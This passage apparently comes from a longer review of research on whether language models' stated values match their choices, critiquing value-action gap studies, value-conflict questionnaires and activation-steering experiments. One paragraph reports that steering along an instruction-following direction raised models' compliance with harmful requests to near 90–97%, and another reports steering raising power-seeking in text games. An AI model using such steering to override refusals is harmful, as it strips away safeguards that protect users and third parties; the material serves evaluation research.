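Another check compares the values a model states with the actions it chooses. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) used 56 values from Schwartz's work and 132 settings, each combining a country with a topic, such as health in Nigeria. For every value in every setting, a language model wrote one action that fits the value and one that goes against it, making 14,784 actions in total. Seven models then stated how much they agreed with each value and, separately, picked one of the two actions. Each task used eight versions of the prompt.

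The main measure, an alignment rate, averaged 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.18 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The rate is an F1 score that combines the share of a model's stated disagreements that reappear in its actions with the share of its disagreeing actions that match a stated disagreement. These scores make the mismatch look worse than it is, because only 20–30% of the answers are disagreements and F1 scores tend to be low for a rare category. By a plain count, statement and action conflicted in 14% to 19% of 7,392 cases, depending on the model.

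The plain count overstates the models' consistency, though. A model that agreed at random 80% of the time in both tasks would match itself in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. The observed 81–86% is clearly higher, but far from perfect.

Each model's mismatches also tend to run in one direction. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 1,385 of 1,421 were cases where the model rejected a value and then picked the action that supports it. For Claude Sonnet 4, 903 of 1,106 were cases where the model endorsed a value and then did not pick the action that supports it. This imbalance suggests a general answering habit in one of the tasks more than dozens of separate failures to act on a value.

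Some actions are also poor tests of the value. In a setting about religion in the United States, a model agreed that loyalty matters but selected the option of publicly criticising fellow believers when it disagreed with them, "rather than showing unwavering support for them in every instance". Someone can value loyalty without supporting a group unconditionally. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that forced choices may oversimplify. The model also only selects a description of an action and does not carry it out.

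In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) had models write advice instead. For each of 4,941 requests for guidance, a model labelled each of Schwartz's ten values by whether advice should encourage it, discourage it or stay neutral. The model then answered the user twice, once directly and once after four steps of written reasoning. A grader looked for the same ten values in the answers. The table shows macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, on a sample of about 500 requests.

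| Model | Direct answer | After reasoning | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

All four models beat chance by a modest margin, and reasoning lowered the match for three of them. But the scoring treats a value the answer doesn't express as neutral. If a model's stated values include seven that advice should encourage, and its short answer expresses three of them, it gets four mismatches even though the answer doesn't contradict any stated value. On the full set, GPT-4o's direct answers differed from its stated values by an average of 3.4 steps, summed across all ten values. The answers could have left out three values the model endorsed, or reversed one or two. Only a reversal would be good evidence that the model doesn't act on its stated values.

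Rakshit and colleagues found that stimulation, power and achievement often appeared in GPT-4o's reasoning but not in its answer, while security and universalism more often appeared in both. They describe this effect of reasoning as a failure, but it could equally be sound deliberation, since one can weigh achievement and reasonably decide against it. The prompts for advice also defined the ten values, so they may have introduced some of those values into the answers.

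### The same situations in several formats

These comparisons change several things at once. *STONIC* held more of them fixed by giving 35 model configurations the same 5,144 situations in every format. Each configuration rated ready-made responses one at a time, chose between two of them at a time, shown in both orders, and wrote its own answer. Later it chose between its own answer and the ready-made ones.

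Seventeen of the 35 configurations gave enough usable data to compare ratings with choices. Most of the other 18 were base models, which have had no training in following instructions and often gave no valid answer. In the median usable configuration, the higher-rated response was chosen about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Ten of the 17 also met the researchers' stricter requirements, including a consistent direction across the four collections the situations came from.

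The researchers then used a value classifier to turn the responses into profiles over Schwartz's ten values and compared each model's value rankings across formats.

| Formats compared | Median rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | 0.73 |
| Choices and free answers | 0.50 |
| Ratings and free answers | 0.43 |
| 40-item questionnaire and free answers | 0.04 |

Part of this pattern comes from the grading. Ratings and choices use the same ready-made responses, so an error in labelling those responses affects both profiles and raises their correlation. The free answers are new texts with their own labelling errors. ValueLlama, the classifier from GPV, found no value in almost half of them, while another grader found several values in nearly all. No configuration had enough usable labels in all four collections, so the researchers don't claim that any model has a single profile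 across formats, and their data don't show that any model lacks one.

The comparison with a model's own answers needs no value classifier. On a scale from −1 (always prefers the ready-made response) to +1 (always prefers its own), the median was 0.79, and all 17 eligible configurations preferred their own. This is strong behavioural consistency, but a model might prefer its own answer for its style or length rather than its values. Offering it another model's answer that expresses the same values would help to separate these explanations.

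*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* covers ten models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The models answered a 40-item questionnaire and 1,440 questions, based on 36 scenarios, that set one value against an opposing one. After adjusting for each model's general level of scoring, the researchers measured how far each value's score moved between the questionnaire and the conflict questions, in points on a six-point scale. These were the largest consistent shifts.

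| Value | Average shift from questionnaire to conflict | Models that moved this way |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition | +0.78 | 10 of 10 |
| Self-direction | +0.65 | 8 of 10 |
| Benevolence | +0.64 | 10 of 10 |
| Power | −0.38 | 9 of 10 |
| Universalism | −0.53 | 8 of 10 |
| Conformity | −0.99 | 9 of 10 |

The researchers interpret this as a move from broad ideals to practical priorities, but it might also reflect how they wrote the scenarios. Power appears in only six of the 36, and in one of these a country seeks "absolute regional dominance" through a water project that devastates its neighbours' environment. A model that rates power moderately on a questionnaire could still reasonably reject it in that scenario, because the wording ties power to serious harm.

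A separate endorsement score captures information that a single score would miss. When the prompt assigned a role on one side of a conflict, the behaviour in the answer followed the role for 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, much as o3-mini followed its instructions in AdAEM's priming test. The gap between supporting and opposing roles was largest for power, at 3.20 points. Yet when a question invited praise of power, the models' endorsement of it averaged −0.06 on the scale from −2 to +2. When a question invited criticism of universalism, their endorsement of it still averaged +0.79 and was not negative for any of the ten models.

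The role and endorsement results come from different prompts, so they don't show a model complying and disapproving in the same answer. But prompts that invite praise and prompts that invite criticism slant in opposite directions, so endorsement that stays positive under both is hard to explain as mirroring. This makes universalism and self-direction (+0.57 under criticism) the best candidates here for values that the models hold whatever the question favours.

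### Default and prompted values inside the model

An evaluator might try to settle the matter by looking inside the model for the source of a value. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* compares values a model expresses by default with values that a prompt tells it to hold. Most of the detailed results are for Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. For each token it processes, each layer of this model passes on 3,584 numbers, called activations, which together define a point in a space with 3,584 dimensions. The researchers looked for the direction in that space associated with expressing a given value.

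They started from 26,334 opening questions that people had put to chatbots. The model answered with no system prompt, and again with a system prompt telling it to prioritise one value, such as stimulation. GPT-4o-mini then sorted the answers into those that express the value and those that don't, and agreed with human annotators 91.5% of the time on a sample. The researchers averaged the activations over all the tokens in each answer and took

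v = (mean over answers that express the value) − (mean over answers that don't)

They did this separately for the two sets of answers, so each value has a default direction d and a prompted direction p. As an invented example, suppose there are two activations instead of 3,584, and the default answers that express achievement average (5, 2) while the others average (1, 2). Then d = (4, 0). If the prompted answers give p = (3, 3), the cosine of the angle between d and p is 12/(4 × √18) = 0.71. A cosine of 1 means the two directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles.

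In the real model, the two directions for the same value had a positive cosine. Two random directions in so large a space would be almost exactly at right angles, so the overlap is not due to chance. Neurons that contribute to both directions also outnumbered those specific to either one, under every threshold the researchers tried. The shared parts of the ten values were arranged much like Schwartz's circle, most clearly for its four broad groups, while the parts that differ were not. So the overlap seems to contain the meaning of the values.

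To find what each direction contributes alone, the researchers removed the overlap. For the prompted direction the calculation is

p − (p·d / d·d) d

which in the example gives (3, 3) − 0.75 × (4, 0) = (0, 3). They then steered the model, adding a multiple of a direction to its activations while it wrote, and measured how much the score for the target value rose. The figures are averages over ten values and five languages.

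| Direction added | Questionnaire (scale 1 to 6) | Free answers (scale 0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Default | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Default, overlap removed | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | +1.62 | +0.52 |

Steering with either full direction causes the model to express the value. When the overlap between the two directions is removed, the prompted direction keeps most of its effect on the questionnaire, while the default direction loses most of its effect. In free answers, the two remainders work about equally well. The prompted direction's advantage therefore depends on the test, and the researchers had used the questionnaire to choose the steering layer and strength.

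Steering also changed behaviour in a set of text-based games. The default power direction raised the model's power-seeking score by 6.6% and the prompted power direction raised it by 11.3%, while both benevolence directions lowered it by about 3%.

Steering with the default direction for achievement also produced more varied text, with frequent words such as "work" and "project", whereas the prompted direction led to "achievement" and "goals". More importantly, subtracting d from p for each of the ten values gives results that point in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.476. A value prompt therefore seems to add something that has little to do with the particular value.

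The researchers propose that this common part is a readiness to follow instructions. To test this, they gave models harmful requests along with system prompts urging them to comply, and steered along the average difference, which they had found using prompts about values. The requests' success rate rose from 13.3% to 97.2% for Llama 3.1 8B on one set, and from 27.0% to 89.0% for Qwen2.5 7B. Steering also made models better at following instructions about grammatical gender in translation, but not at producing strictly formatted output.

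An evaluator might be able to detect when the prompt supplied the value in an answer by checking whether the model's activations lie far along the common direction while it answers. The researchers suggest a related use, detecting attempts to exploit a model's obedience, but they don't test whether this measurement can identify the source of a value in a single answer.

It might not work for slanted questions, because the prompts in the study tell the model outright which value to hold. A phrase like "Ambitious people put in the hours" gives no such instruction and might influence the model through a different internal process.

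The default direction also doesn't isolate the model's own values. It comes from answers the model gave without being instructed to hold the value, but those answers still respond to questions. In the researchers' example for achievement, the answer that expresses the value replies to "How can I increase my salary?", while the answer that doesn't express it replies to someone who wants to stop measuring their self-worth by their productivity. The difference between the averages therefore includes the difference between the questions. A model that only mirrored the values in the question would express achievement in the first case and not in the second, so the method would find a default achievement direction in it too.

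A direction does not measure how much the model favours a value. The researchers found directions for all ten values, including ones that the model ranks low, and steering along them shows only that the model can express each value. A direction that detects a value well can also be less effective for steering. A classifier trained on the activations recognised value expression accurately (an F1 score of about 0.95), but steering along the direction it had learned raised questionnaire scores by 1.72 points, compared with 2.41 for the default direction at the same strength.

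Internal signals may not carry over to new questions either. *STONIC* trained simple predictors on models' activations. Predictors of ratings worked on situations from other collections, but predictors of choices did worse there than predictors trained on shuffled labels. They were more accurate with activations from after the model had begun its answer than with activations from the end of the prompt, which is unsurprising because the later activations contain the decision.

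A better experiment for this purpose would extract a third direction from pairs of questions with the same facts and opposite slants. The evaluator would check, on new questions, whether a high reading along that direction predicts which answers change when the slant is reversed. If it did, one version of a question might be enough to flag an answer as mirroring. But the evaluator would still need reversed pairs to validate this detector, so the detector could only supplement the behavioural test.

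### Sensitivity to context or bad measurement

The main objection to all these comparisons is that a model with good values should score differently on different tests. For example, it should advise the parent with the start-up offer differently from a single worker with the same offer. On this view, which also appears in the value-conflict study, one profile is at best a partial summary, and disagreement between tests shows how the model adapts its priorities to the situation.

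Some of the evidence fits this view. In the value-conflict study, an average of 7.8 of the ten models moved in the same direction for each value, compared with about 6.2 if each had moved at random. When the researchers used three different wordings to put one model under time pressure, its priorities shifted in similar ways each time, with an average correlation of 0.835. Random error would not produce such consistent shifts, but a slant in the scenarios would, because every model answered the same ones.

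To tell good sensitivity from bad measurement, the evaluator has to change the facts and the format separately. Here are two invented models, with the share of their answers that favour achievement.

| Question about overwork | Context-sensitive model | Format-dependent model |
|---|---|---|
| Single worker, short choice | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Single worker, long answer | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Parent of struggling children, short choice | 0.4 | 0.8 |
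| Parent of struggling children, long answer | 0.4 | 0.4 |

An evaluator who compares only short choices about single workers with long answers about parents gets the same scores, 0.8 and 0.4, for both models. The evaluator needs all four combinations of circumstances and answer length to see that the first model responds to the person's circumstances and the second to the length of the answer. Asking each question with both slants would also reveal whether a model mirrors the slant, which it can do as consistently as it could exercise good judgement. The context-sensitive model's scores should change with the facts by about the same amount in each format, stay the same when only the slant changes, and show the same pattern on new scenarios.

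The evaluator should decide in advance which changes to a question ought to affect the model's answer, since almost any shift can look reasonable afterwards. A change in family circumstances clearly should affect it, while a change in the order of the options clearly shouldn't. Time pressure is harder to classify because urgency is sometimes a good reason to put security first.

None of the studies here runs this whole design. The comparison of questionnaires with value conflicts changes both the facts and the format, as does the comparison of the table's first and last rows, so it can't separate the two explanations. The comparison of stated values with chosen actions keeps the country and topic fixed but moves from a general value to a particular action. Both Nair and Wang's study and *STONIC* use the same situations in each format, so different facts can't explain the disagreement they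 found. The remaining explanations are noise, grading error or an effect of the format itself.

The answer format can legitimately affect which values a model expresses. A one-word choice forces the model to rank two values, while a long answer may reasonably open with a consideration that the model then decides is outweighed. This doesn't justify the model's long answer to the technician's dilemma, because the prompt told it to begin with arguments for the action it agreed with. The model began with reasons to report the client even though it had chosen not to report him.
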